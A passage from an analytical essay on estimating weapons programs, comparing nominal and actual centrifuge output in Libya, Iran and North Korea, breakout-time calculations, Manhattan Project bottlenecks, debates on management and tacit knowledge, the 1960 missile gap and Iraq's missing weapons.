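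Libya received 20 complete centrifuges in 1997, with parts for about 200 more, and later ordered 10,000 of a better model through the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. At a nominal 5 SWU a year each, those 10,000 machines would provide 50,000 SWU a year, enough for ten bombs. When Libya gave up the program in December 2003, inspectors found large quantities of parts for the better model, many still in their crates, but not the rotors, without which a centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. Libya had assembled only a few small groups of the older machines and had produced no enriched uranium.

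The Silberman-Robb commission found that American agencies had been accurate about what Libya had bought but less successful at judging how well Libya could use it. One would expect this of analysts with good sources among the sellers, because shipping records list parts but don't show whether the buyer can assemble them.

### How much an Iranian centrifuge achieved

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, is the best case for studying the last two stages, because IAEA inspectors reported both the number of machines and the amount of uranium they enriched. Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), by the analyst Joshua Pollack, collects 33 published estimates of what one machine could do in a year and separates *nominal*, or nameplate, figures from *actual* ones.

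| Date | Estimate (SWU a year) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 7 to 15 | actual |
| September 2003 | 2 | actual |
| March 2004 | 3 | nominal |
| April 2006 | 2.3 | actual |
| January 2008 | 1.4 | actual |
| September 2009 | 0.5 | actual |
| February 2010 | 0.5 to 1.0 | actual |

The first figures came from officials who had only just seen the IR-1. Pollack suggests that they had more modern centrifuges in mind, whereas the IR-1's design goes back to the 1960s. The estimates then fell each time new information arrived. Newcomers to the debate usually used the information first, and the established experts followed. The experts may have been attached to figures they had already published.

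A figure labelled "actual" can still be a nameplate figure, as a 2006 estimate for Iran's centrifuges shows. In *More Fun With SWU*, published on Arms Control Wonk, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis started from a statement by the head of Iran's atomic agency that 48,000 centrifuges would produce 30 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year. That takes about 109,000 SWU, or 2.3 per machine. The division is correct, but it describes a plant Iran was planning, not one it was running. Other analysts used the same official's remarks and got figures between 1.4 and 2.7.

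By 2009 the IAEA had published enough data for analysts to work backward from the product. They calculated how much separative work had gone into the enriched uranium made at Natanz and divided it by the number of machines. The result was a fraction of the nominal figure. *What is Iran’s competence in operating centrifuges?* (Albright, Brannan and Stricker, July 2010) put the average at 0.9 SWU across 3,936 machines.

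Albright and his colleagues published this partly to rebut Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, who had said that the centrifuges were working at 20% efficiency. They calculated 45% to 66%. Some of the disagreement was over old data, but the choice of rating matters as much. Albright's group divided 0.9 SWU by targets of between 1.36 and 2 SWU that Iran appeared to have set. Dividing by a nominal rating of 3 SWU gives 30% for the same machines.

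The nominal figure of 3 SWU is itself doubtful. Pollack traces it to a belief that the IR-1 descended from one European design, but most experts thought it descended from another and put its maximum output at about 2. Units may have added to the confusion, because SWU figures can refer to the uranium alone or to the heavier uranium gas, and figures for the gas are about 50% larger. In 2014 the head of Iran's atomic agency said the IR-1's nominal output was over 3 SWU and its real output was under 2. Heinonen and Henderson presume that he meant the gas, which would make his "under 2" about 1.3 for the uranium alone. The same conversion would make his nominal 3 about 2.

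The table below calculates the difference for the roughly 9,000 centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz in November 2009, assuming that one bomb requires 5,000 SWU. The rows combine figures from different dates, so they illustrate the size of the errors, not the plant's history.

| What the estimator counts | Machines | SWU each | SWU a year | Bombs' worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned plant | 48,000 | 2.3 | 110,400 | 22 |
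| Installed machines at the nominal figure | 9,000 | 3 | 27,000 | 5.4 |
| Installed machines at measured performance | 9,000 | 0.9 | 8,100 | 1.6 |
| Enriching machines at measured performance | 3,936 | 0.9 | 3,542 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the number of installed machines by the nominal figure would have overstated the plant's work nearly eightfold. Even the 0.7 figure measures capacity rather than output of bomb material, because Natanz was making only reactor-grade uranium.

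Multiplying the number of machines by their average performance also assumes that the average doesn't change with the number running, and at Natanz it did. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) tracks average performance per machine by quarter. The average was between 0.5 and 0.65 for most of 2009 and jumped to about 0.9 that winter, just as the number of machines enriching fell from about 5,000 to under 4,000. Stuxnet, malware that destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, probably caused the fall. The average may have jumped because the machines still running were mostly the better ones. When Iran brought the weaker groups back, the average fell to 0.74 by August 2011.

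So a count of machines could mislead even about the direction of change. In 2011 Iran was using 5,860 centrifuges to produce what 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Albright and Walrond list several possible reasons, including ageing machines, lasting damage from Stuxnet and imprecise manufacturing, and conclude that the data are too general to choose between them. (Their averages are also a little low, since they leave out slightly enriched uranium that Iran had dumped from failing machines, which they put at about 10% of the work.)

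The later models have performed better, but they also produce less than claimed. Iran claims 10 SWU a year for each IR-6, while outside analysts use 6.6. Just before the 2025 strikes, Iran was running about 10,700 (73%) of the 14,600 advanced centrifuges it had installed.

Without inspectors, estimates can be very wide, as they are for North Korea. In 2023 VERTIC, a London group that studies treaty verification, estimated that the country could have made between 280 kg and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*. After North Korea published photographs from inside its plants, VERTIC used them to narrow the range to between 1.8 and 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025, mostly by counting more centrifuges per hall and dropping some earlier scenarios. After another plant opened in June 2026, the group put total capacity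 at about 91,000 SWU a year, enough for 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). Actual output could be lower, because the photographs can't show how many of the machines break down.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Analysts calculate it by dividing the separative work still to do by the work the centrifuges can do in a day. The result is a minimum because it assumes that every machine starts immediately and runs continuously at its rated or proven performance.

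The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed at a breakout time of a year, an estimate that depended on the performance of the IR-1 centrifuge. The agreement allowed 5,060 machines for enrichment. American officials credited each with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, for a total of about 5,000 SWU, or enough for one bomb in about a year. Iran's own figure of 0.66 implies 18 months. Heinonen and Henderson inferred 1.3, which gives about nine months by simple division, though they put the actual time at seven or eight. Because the negotiators wanted to be sure of a minimum breakout time, a high estimate of performance was the cautious choice.

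Iran later greatly reduced the remaining work by stockpiling uranium enriched to 60%, which takes more than 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, calculated that in May 2025 Iran's main plants could do about 130 SWU a day and that one bomb needed only 96 more. At that rate, one bomb would take about 18 hours and five would take just under four days, which they reported as about a week. They warned that the real time would probably be longer, because machines can underperform and Iran might not use all of them.

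US intelligence gave a similar figure, "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Yet a public assessment from the same year stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Producing the uranium was also only one stage of making a bomb. Before June 2025, American agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to produce a usable one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

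Breakout time also covers only the plants that Iran had declared, although the US government long thought Iran more likely to use a secret one. The April 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service paper concluded that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's capability. It quotes a State Department official who found the concept useful for structuring the negotiations and for "selling" the deal politically, which may explain why a theoretical minimum became so prominent.

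In June 2025 Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). American agencies lengthened their estimate of the time Iran would need to build a complete bomb to between nine months and a year. That estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after a second, longer campaign that began in February. The new attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, and Iran apparently still had its enriched uranium. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, who had also judged that Iran could build a weapon within a year.

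No one can now give a single useful estimate of how long the uranium alone would take. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, a website that follows the program, calculated how long hypothetical secret plants would need to enrich enough uranium for five bombs. The time ranges from at least 15 days with 3,132 advanced centrifuges and Iran's 60% enriched uranium to more than four years with 1,044 centrifuges and natural uranium. Neither figure includes the time to build the plant. Iran might salvage some of the 3,930 advanced centrifuges that were installed but idle at the time of the strikes. It may also have others in storage, because inspectors have been unable to monitor its centrifuge production since early 2021.

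By October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still called the effect of both campaigns unclear, although American and Iranian officials agreed that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The IAEA puts the stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium gas enriched to 60%, but its inspectors have not been able to check it since the strikes. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the 2025 bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material. Calculating a breakout time for Isfahan would require guessing how many centrifuges it has, if any.

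## Finding the stage that limits output and judging how well a program is run

Enriching uranium is only one step in making a bomb, and the slowest step limits the output of the whole program. An estimator who has rated every centrifuge correctly still has to find that step and judge how much output the program loses through bad management and lack of skill. Satellite images can help find the slowest step, but they show almost nothing about management or skill.

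### Mapping the stages

The simplest way to map a program is to work backwards from the finished product, listing what each step needs from the one before. The estimator then expresses every step's capacity in the same unit, finished products a year. For example, a hypothetical program turns ore into uranium gas, enriches the gas, and then casts and machines the enriched metal into bomb parts.

| Stage | Capacity (bombs a year) | With enrichment doubled | With metalworking doubled |
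|---|---|---|---|
| Making uranium gas | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Enrichment | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Metalworking | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Finished bombs | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Doubling the enrichment plant, which outsiders are most likely to have found and measured, adds no bombs. Doubling the metal workshop, which might fit in one ordinary building, doubles the total. Tripling it raises the total only to 8, because the gas plant then limits output.

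In this program the enrichment plant supplies enough uranium for 8 bombs a year and the workshop uses enough for 3, so 5 bombs' worth of enriched uranium goes into storage every year. A growing stock of half-finished material is a good sign that the bottleneck is at a later stage. The stock also means the estimate can go out of date quickly. After four years it holds enough for 20 bombs, and a much bigger workshop could for a while finish more bombs a year than the enrichment plant can supply.

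Uncertainty about the stages lowers the best estimate, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that each of the three stages is equally likely to have a capacity of 5 or 15, so that the average for each is 10. Output reaches 15 only if all three are high, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is 5. The average is 6.25, so an estimator who enters 10 for every stage gets a result that is 60% too high. With six such stages the average falls to about 5.2. (This assumes that the stages vary independently. If a competent program tends to be good at everything, the gap is smaller.)

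### Oak Ridge: plants without output

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, shows that a plant can look finished and still be far from producing. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project built two enormous plants that enriched uranium by different methods. One of them, Y-12, sent streams of charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. Its machines, called calutrons, stood between huge magnets in arrangements known as racetracks. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks* gives the wartime total as nine Alpha racetracks and eight smaller Beta ones. Each Alpha track was 122 feet long and contained 96 calutron tanks.

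Y-12's bottleneck moved several times before the plant produced much. The builders ran short of copper for the magnets and used silver instead. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators then became the most serious threat to the deadline set by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

By the autumn of 1943 the first Alpha racetrack was ready to start, and managers were hiring and training almost 5,000 people to operate and maintain the plant. Atomic Archive recounts that between October and mid-December, vacuum tanks leaked and shifted out of line, welds failed, and operators made frequent mistakes. Worst of all, the magnet coils kept shorting out. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)* describes weeks when the calutrons hardly ever held a steady beam. When engineers opened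 some of the failed coils in December, they found rust and sediment in the cooling oil. Groves came to inspect the problem on 15 December and had the coils sent back to the manufacturer.

An outside analyst who counted the tanks and staff that month would have estimated that the racetrack was producing its full design output, when it was producing close to zero. Oak Ridge had skipped the pilot plant that might have exposed these faults earlier, so the hurried schedule was a reason to expect a bad start.

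The other plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas through a barrier whose millions of microscopic holes let through slightly more of the lighter isotope. Each pass enriched the gas very little, so it had to go through a long series of barriers. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* puts the cost at $500 million and the workforce at 12,000. The building measured half a mile by 1,000 feet. Construction began in June 1943, before engineers had finished designing the process, and the plant was one-third complete before anyone had a working barrier, according to the Nuclear Museum.

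A factory to make the barriers was still under construction in Decatur, Illinois, when the contractor Kellex developed a better material in the autumn of 1943. Switching would mean stripping and re-equipping the factory, and might delay K-25. The chemist Harold Urey warned that giving up the original barrier would prevent the project from making enough uranium-235 for a bomb by this method. Groves switched anyway in January 1944, as the Nuclear Museum describes.

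While the barrier was missing, K-25's size did not affect its output. Groves's planners responded as good estimators should. According to the National Park Service's *K-25 History Center*, they cut K-25's target to 50% enrichment and decided to double Y-12's capacity.

The project eventually got more from its plants by connecting them. Groves took up a suggestion from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, to add a third process, thermal diffusion. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, reports that the Navy was already building such a plant in Philadelphia and that a team sent by Groves judged that the project could build one too. In the winter of 1944–45, managers ran the three processes in tandem on a complicated feed schedule to produce as much enriched uranium as possible, according to Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge*.

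This works because a calutron handles a roughly fixed amount of uranium. If another plant has already raised the uranium-235 in the calutron's feed from 0.7% to 1.4%, the calutron collects about twice as much uranium-235. An analyst who treated the three plants as separate routes to a bomb might have dismissed thermal diffusion, which enriched uranium only slightly, and would have underestimated the total.

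By that winter nine Alpha and three Beta racetracks were operating. They still produced less than they were designed to, but better maintenance and chemistry had made them much more reliable. Oak Ridge had gone from almost nothing to a working system in about a year.

### Hymans on political interference

Other programs, with more published science to draw on, never got through their start-up troubles. Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), blames the way governments manage their scientists. He counts 17 dedicated nuclear weapons projects, in which a government had decided to build a bomb rather than just explore the idea.

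| Projects started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Later bomb projects were slower than earlier ones, though they should have been faster if technology were the main constraint. A lack of money doesn't explain the decline either. Hymans reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that the countries that failed had considerably higher average incomes when they started than those that succeeded.

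Hymans thinks a project runs well when its scientists have ample resources, control their own work and feel committed to the goal, usually out of national pride. Leaders can help by inspiring them and clearing obstacles, but they do damage by giving technical orders or promoting loyal people over able ones. He expects this damage mostly in what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a "big man" rules and no institution stops him from interfering. Leaders have more to lose by interfering in states with strong, rule-bound bureaucracies.

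His main example of failure is Iraq. In the 1980s Iraq tried to enrich uranium with the electromagnetic method used at Y-12 some 40 years earlier. It spent roughly $1 billion over nearly a decade and produced tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Western intelligence agencies and the IAEA did not know about the project until the end of the 1991 Gulf War.

After finding large, well-stocked secret facilities, many knowledgeable observers made the opposite error and concluded that Saddam Hussein had been within months of a bomb. When the IAEA later gave a longer timetable, Washington dismissed it as complacent. Hymans thinks even the IAEA overestimated Iraq's program.

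Iraq's crash program of 1990 supports his view. After invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before. Using that uranium should have removed the bottleneck that everyone was watching, but the work ran into technical problems and made almost no progress, and the later stages were in poor shape too.

Hymans uses China as his example of success under a bad system. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. He gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the scientists from Mao Zedong's politics and chose them for their expertise. If the project had merely kept to its schedule, it would have run into the Cultural Revolution, during which many top scientists and engineers ended up doing farm work. The Cultural Revolution did stall China's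 nuclear submarine project.

### How far to trust the argument

Iraq is a weaker case for Hymans than it first appears. In a review forum (McAllister, Chase et al., 2013), Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Saddam mostly left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, but they achieved little. Heavy interference began only in 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. Kampani blames Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist in charge, who kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on his own technical approach over the proven American calutron. Iraq also lacked skilled people and had a weak industrial base.

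Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, pointed to the Soviet Union, a politicised state that nevertheless built a bomb in about four years, faster than any country but the United States. The United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that an exceptional manager can overcome. He also called the index crude.

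The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. If a bad system with a good manager can succeed, an estimator needs to know who is managing the project and how much protection he has, which outsiders often learn only afterwards. Hymans's argument is therefore a good reason to lengthen the average forecast, but it would be a mistake to use it to set a date for one country.

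The number of cases is also small. The 17-year average comes from only three countries, with South Africa taking 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. The difference in success rates is harder to explain by chance. Leaving out Iran, whose outcome was still open, 10 of the 16 projects succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the starting date made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 100 chance of all seven being among the ten successes.

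That result depends on which projects the list includes. It omits the wartime bomb research of Germany and Japan, perhaps because neither government fully committed to it. Adding both as early failures raises the chance of a gap that large from about 1% to about 8%.

### The record of forecasts

Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan examined the data behind statistical predictions of this kind in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009). Hymans cites their article for the data sets' disagreements and shared problems, and he calls all such lists quite unreliable. His own corrections show how much the lists depend on judgment. He removed Argentina, which the original data set listed as pursuing a bomb from 1978 to 1990, because his research found that it never had a weapons project. He upgraded Yugoslavia from exploring to pursuing, and he dated North Korea's success to 2009 because he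 considers its 2006 test a failure. None of these changes affects the overall trend much.

Forecasts based on technology and money have fit this record poorly. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making bombs. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear program, wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with the will and resources could make one in under three years. No project on Hymans's list that started after 1970 took less than five years. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought $100 million was enough to become a nuclear power, but Iraq had spent ten times that without success.

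Hymans chose these forecasts to support his argument. Others erred the other way, including the American estimates that put the first Soviet bomb years too late. Iran's program has taken decades, but it is hard to use as evidence for either side because a government that deliberately stops short of a bomb looks much like one that can't build it.

### Skills that documents don't carry

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a related argument about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists and concluded that the main obstacle is acquiring *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and can't fully write down. Microbes react to small changes in handling, so a team that follows a published method exactly may still fail. Experience with one microbe transfers poorly to another.

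These skills can take years to acquire. The Soviet laboratory Vector opened in the 1970s with leading virologists and a well-known smallpox expert as director. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explained that its staff still needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced people at another Soviet facility. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades. An analyst who assumed that Vector's output began when its laboratories opened would have been about five years too early.

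Organisations can also lose these skills. In the early 2000s, the United States struggled to reproduce a foam material for Trident missile warheads because specialists had retired since the Cold War (forum on the book by Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). So a plant's past output is weak evidence of what it could make after a long pause.

Spending was a poor guide to results in the Soviet and American biological weapons programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the Soviet program at about $35 billion over some sixty years and the American one at about $700 million over 27. Yet she judges that the two had achieved similar results by the 1960s, although the Soviets had started 20 years earlier. The Soviet program expanded greatly in its last two decades but failed in its main aim for that period, which was to produce weapons from genetically engineered microbes. She blames political intrusion, scattered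 teams and secrecy, which kept one laboratory's discoveries from reaching others.

Secrecy tends to make a program less efficient, which matters when estimating its output. Managers choose staff for loyalty and restrict what colleagues may tell one another. The Manhattan Project was secret too, but Montgomery credits Oppenheimer with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and helping its separate parts work together.

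In the same forum, Hymans objected that the book never clearly defines success. The Soviet Union made anthrax by the ton, and a leak from a plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that an agent is not a weapon until its makers can deliver it and cause mass casualties. Both positions are defensible, but they lead to different estimates. A general who wants a reliable battlefield weapon would call the Soviet program inefficient, but that judgment would be less reassuring to a city's health officials.

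She also disagreed with Hymans about freedom for scientists. South Africa's biological program had complete freedom from political and military control, and its director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself. Hymans had already answered part of this objection by pointing out that the program did supply the assassination weapons the government had asked for. The two agree that buildings and budgets are poor guides to results. They differ on whether autonomy is the main cause or one of several, and there are still too few programs to settle the question by comparison.

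### Inefficiency as a reserve

Germany's arms production in the Second World War shows how much output can rise when a wasteful system improves. The German index of armaments output, set at 100 for early 1942, reached about 322 in July 1944, a rise of roughly 4% a month. Aircraft production rose from about 15,400 in 1942 to about 39,800 in 1944, though the increase was smaller by weight because factories switched towards single-engined fighters. Output grew despite increasing Allied bombing, and far faster than the stock of machine tools.

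The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed the rise mainly to the slack described earlier, and pointed out that most arms factories worked a single shift. On this view, the capacity already existed when Albert Speer became armaments minister in 1942.

Later historians dispute much of this. Richard Overy argued that Germany had mobilised heavily from the start of the war but used its resources badly. Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), gave more weight to earlier investment in factories that came into full use only later, and to the supply of steel and labour, including forced labour. He also thought Speer's statistics made his record look better than it was because they started from a low point. Lutz Budrass, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb studied the audits of German aircraft firms and found that productivity had been improving before Speer arrived, largely because workers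 and managers were learning.

Each explanation implies a different warning sign for an estimator. Idle evening shifts would have pointed to slack, construction sites in 1940 to investment, and falling hours per aircraft to learning. Whichever explanation is right, an analyst who projected Germany's output of early 1942 forward would have been wrong by a factor of three.

A badly run program therefore also has room to grow. Suppose two plants each make 30 aircraft a year. One has a capacity of 35 and runs well, while the other has a capacity of 100 but runs half the time at 60% efficiency. The second plant could more than triple its production without a new building, provided its suppliers could keep up. A planner who looked only at current output would treat the two plants as equal threats.

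How soon a program can use its reserve depends on the cause of the waste. Y-12 needed months to fix its magnets, and adding a second shift takes as long as finding and training the workers. Vector's experts needed five years to learn their trade. Political interference may last as long as the leader does, although Nie's work in China suggests that one good appointment can sometimes be enough. An estimator who thinks a plant is producing 30% of its capacity should report both output and capacity, along with the suspected fault and a rough guess at how long it would take to fix.

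## Asking what the program has chosen to produce

A well-managed plant with no bottleneck may still produce far less than its capacity, because its owners decide how much to make. Suppose an analyst knows that a missile factory could deliver 100 missiles a year and that its suppliers, launch sites and crews could keep pace. If the government wants the largest force it can get, it will order 100. If it wants only enough to deter an attack, it may order 20. If its engineers have promised a better missile in two years, it may order none and use the factory for space rockets until then.

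Suppose the analyst gives these plans chances of 20%, 50% and 30%. The average is 30 missiles a year, which none of the plans would produce. A range works for uncertainty about efficiency, but here the possible outputs are separate, and "30, give or take 5" would include none of them. It is better to list each plan with its chance and look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

### Evidence of a choice

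Deployment is the best evidence, because a government that has put weapons in the hands of trained units has already carried out its decision. It comes late, though, and a photograph of a launch site doesn't always show whether there is a missile in it. Analysts can get an earlier hint from the facilities built for the next stage. A government needs a workshop to shape the metal if it means to use its enriched uranium, and somewhere to launch its missiles if it means to use them. But leaders sometimes build these facilities as a hedge and leave them empty.

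A large missile force needs thousands of trained people, so a lack of exercises is evidence against its existence. Test flights are more ambiguous, since the same rocket may be meant for launching satellites. Budgets show what leaders will pay for, but secret programs hide their spending. Analysts often have to use a calculation of what the country could afford instead, which is another capacity figure. Public statements are the easiest evidence to fake, and leaders exaggerate their forces to frighten an enemy or understate them to reassure one.

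Finding no weapons is also evidence about what a program has produced, provided that analysts have looked where the weapons would be. American agencies argued for four years over how much weight to give that evidence.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. By the end of the year, American agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles in service by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Forecasts of a huge Soviet bomber force were collapsing at about the same time. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "missiles". The 1958 forecast was much the same, with 100 missiles expected by 1959 or 1960.

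The agencies explained their reasoning most fully in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), an estimate they agreed on that February. The table compares its forecasts with the actual number of launchers, which analysts later worked out from a study of the whole Soviet program.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
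| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agreed forecast ranged from the output of one assembly plant to the output of two. The analysts assumed that the first plant would go from 3 missiles a month to 15 within a year, and that builders would work up to nine launchers a month. On those assumptions, the program would produce 230 missiles by mid-1961 and have 140 of them on launchers. The agencies wrote that they had made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they knew that such delays were usual in programs of this kind.

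An annex estimated that the one-plant and two-plant programs would cost between 30 and 40 billion rubles up to mid-1963, excluding nuclear warheads and research. That was 8 to 10 billion a year, less than 1% of Soviet national product but more than half of what Moscow planned to invest each year in its iron and steel industry. The missiles made up only 10 to 15% of the initial cost, and the launch sites were the likely bottleneck. The analysis was careful, but it could establish only that the Soviet Union could afford the force.

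To make a forecast, the agencies had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted, and they admitted they had no direct intelligence on that. As a guide, they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to be confident of wrecking American bomber bases and other unprotected targets in mid-1961. They got 225 using the best missile performance the evidence allowed, and 470 using the worst. The agencies then judged that Soviet leaders wanted a substantial force for deterrence and for striking first if war seemed imminent. The Air Force's intelligence chief objected that they wanted decisive superiority. He also pointed out that everyone agreed the Soviets could build even the larger force he predicted, so the disagreement was about Soviet aims.

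A second estimate, in August 1960, widened the disagreement. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 missiles, the CIA's director 400, and the Air Force 700.

The first American spy satellite to return usable film flew that month. By the summer of 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the country to show that most of the suspected missile bases were something else or were still in early construction. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and said the number would not rise much in the coming months. The actual number was four, and the agreed forecast for mid-1961 had been 35 to 50 times that.

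The Soviets had decided to deploy very few of their first missile, the SS-6. According to Bird and Bird, it was reliable but unwieldy. Its fuel had to be kept extremely cold and could not stay in the missile for long, and each launcher needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. A smaller missile with storable fuel, the SS-7, was already in development. One exploded at the test range in October 1960, probably killing the head of the Soviet missile forces, but satellites were photographing SS-7 sites by the following June. The Soviets had skipped a generation of missiles, like the owner of the imaginary factory who orders nothing until the better model arrives.

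Some earlier evidence had pointed this way. An expert panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were proceeding at a deliberate pace, yet it still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Analysts also calculated, by analogy with American bases, that a force of about 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but found no trace of them. By September 1960 they had examined about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

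The agencies had reasons not to give this more weight. U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the country, and the tests that had taken place suggested that the Soviets meant to deploy the missile. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had also announced in February 1959 that mass production was under way, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that the announcement was a bluff. A few officers went much further. Kaplan describes briefings in which intelligence officers of the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and missiles, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not disprove.

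Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, made the best suggestion in a footnote of June 1961. He wanted the agencies to give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. A year earlier, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had told Congress that the missile gap had disappeared because the agencies were now judging what Moscow intended to do rather than what it could do. Senators suspected a trick. If every estimate had given both numbers, they could have seen that the forecast had changed because the agencies were estimating something different.

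### McNamara's case for planning against capacity

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, made the best-known argument for planning against capacity in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles when he took office, but had the industry to build many more within a few years. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he could not be certain that it wouldn't. He thought a careful planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case, so the United States built up its own missiles. By the time of the speech it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. He conceded that the United States would not have needed so many if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

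This can be a sound rule for decisions. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. If building too little could mean losing a nuclear war and building too much costs only money, a 10% chance of a Soviet buildup may be reason enough to build. But that is no reason to raise the 10%, and a planner who follows the rule should still record the lower figure as the best estimate.

It also depends on how much warning the planner would get. The CIA's 1960 annex estimated that a launcher took 6 to 9 months to build, or 15 to 18 months if it was hardened against attack. Before 1961 the Soviets might have built launchers unseen. Afterwards satellites could photograph the sites during construction, and the United States was already ahead, so it could have ordered part of its force and waited for signs of a buildup before ordering the rest. McNamara's argument therefore fits the early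 months of 1961 much better than the years that followed, when most of the missiles went into their silos.

Later events can be read as evidence for or against McNamara's view. The Soviet Union did use its capacity, and had more than 1,500 launchers by the mid-1970s. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that the Pentagon's forecasts had been too low for most of the 1960s, so the memory of the missile gap may have led to the opposite mistake. But McNamara also said that the American buildup must have affected Soviet plans. If so, the missiles built as insurance against a Soviet buildup helped to cause it. It is hard to know how many missiles Moscow would have built against a smaller American force.

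### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They admitted having little specific information about the chemical stockpile, but thought it probably held at least 100 tonnes of agents, and possibly 500.

Part of the case rested on Iraq's capacity, because it had rebuilt chemical plants that were *dual-use*, meaning they could serve either civilian industry or weapons. The best known, near Fallujah, made chlorine, which Iraq also needed to treat water. The other part rested on gaps in Iraq's accounting. Iraq had made large quantities of chemical agents in the 1980s and said it had destroyed what was left, but UN inspectors could not match its records to its claims. One Iraqi document implied that about 6,500 chemical bombs were missing, which would have held some 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq also declared about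 8,500 litres of anthrax. Inspectors calculated that its equipment could have made roughly three times as much, and the difference entered the public debate as anthrax that Iraq might still have.

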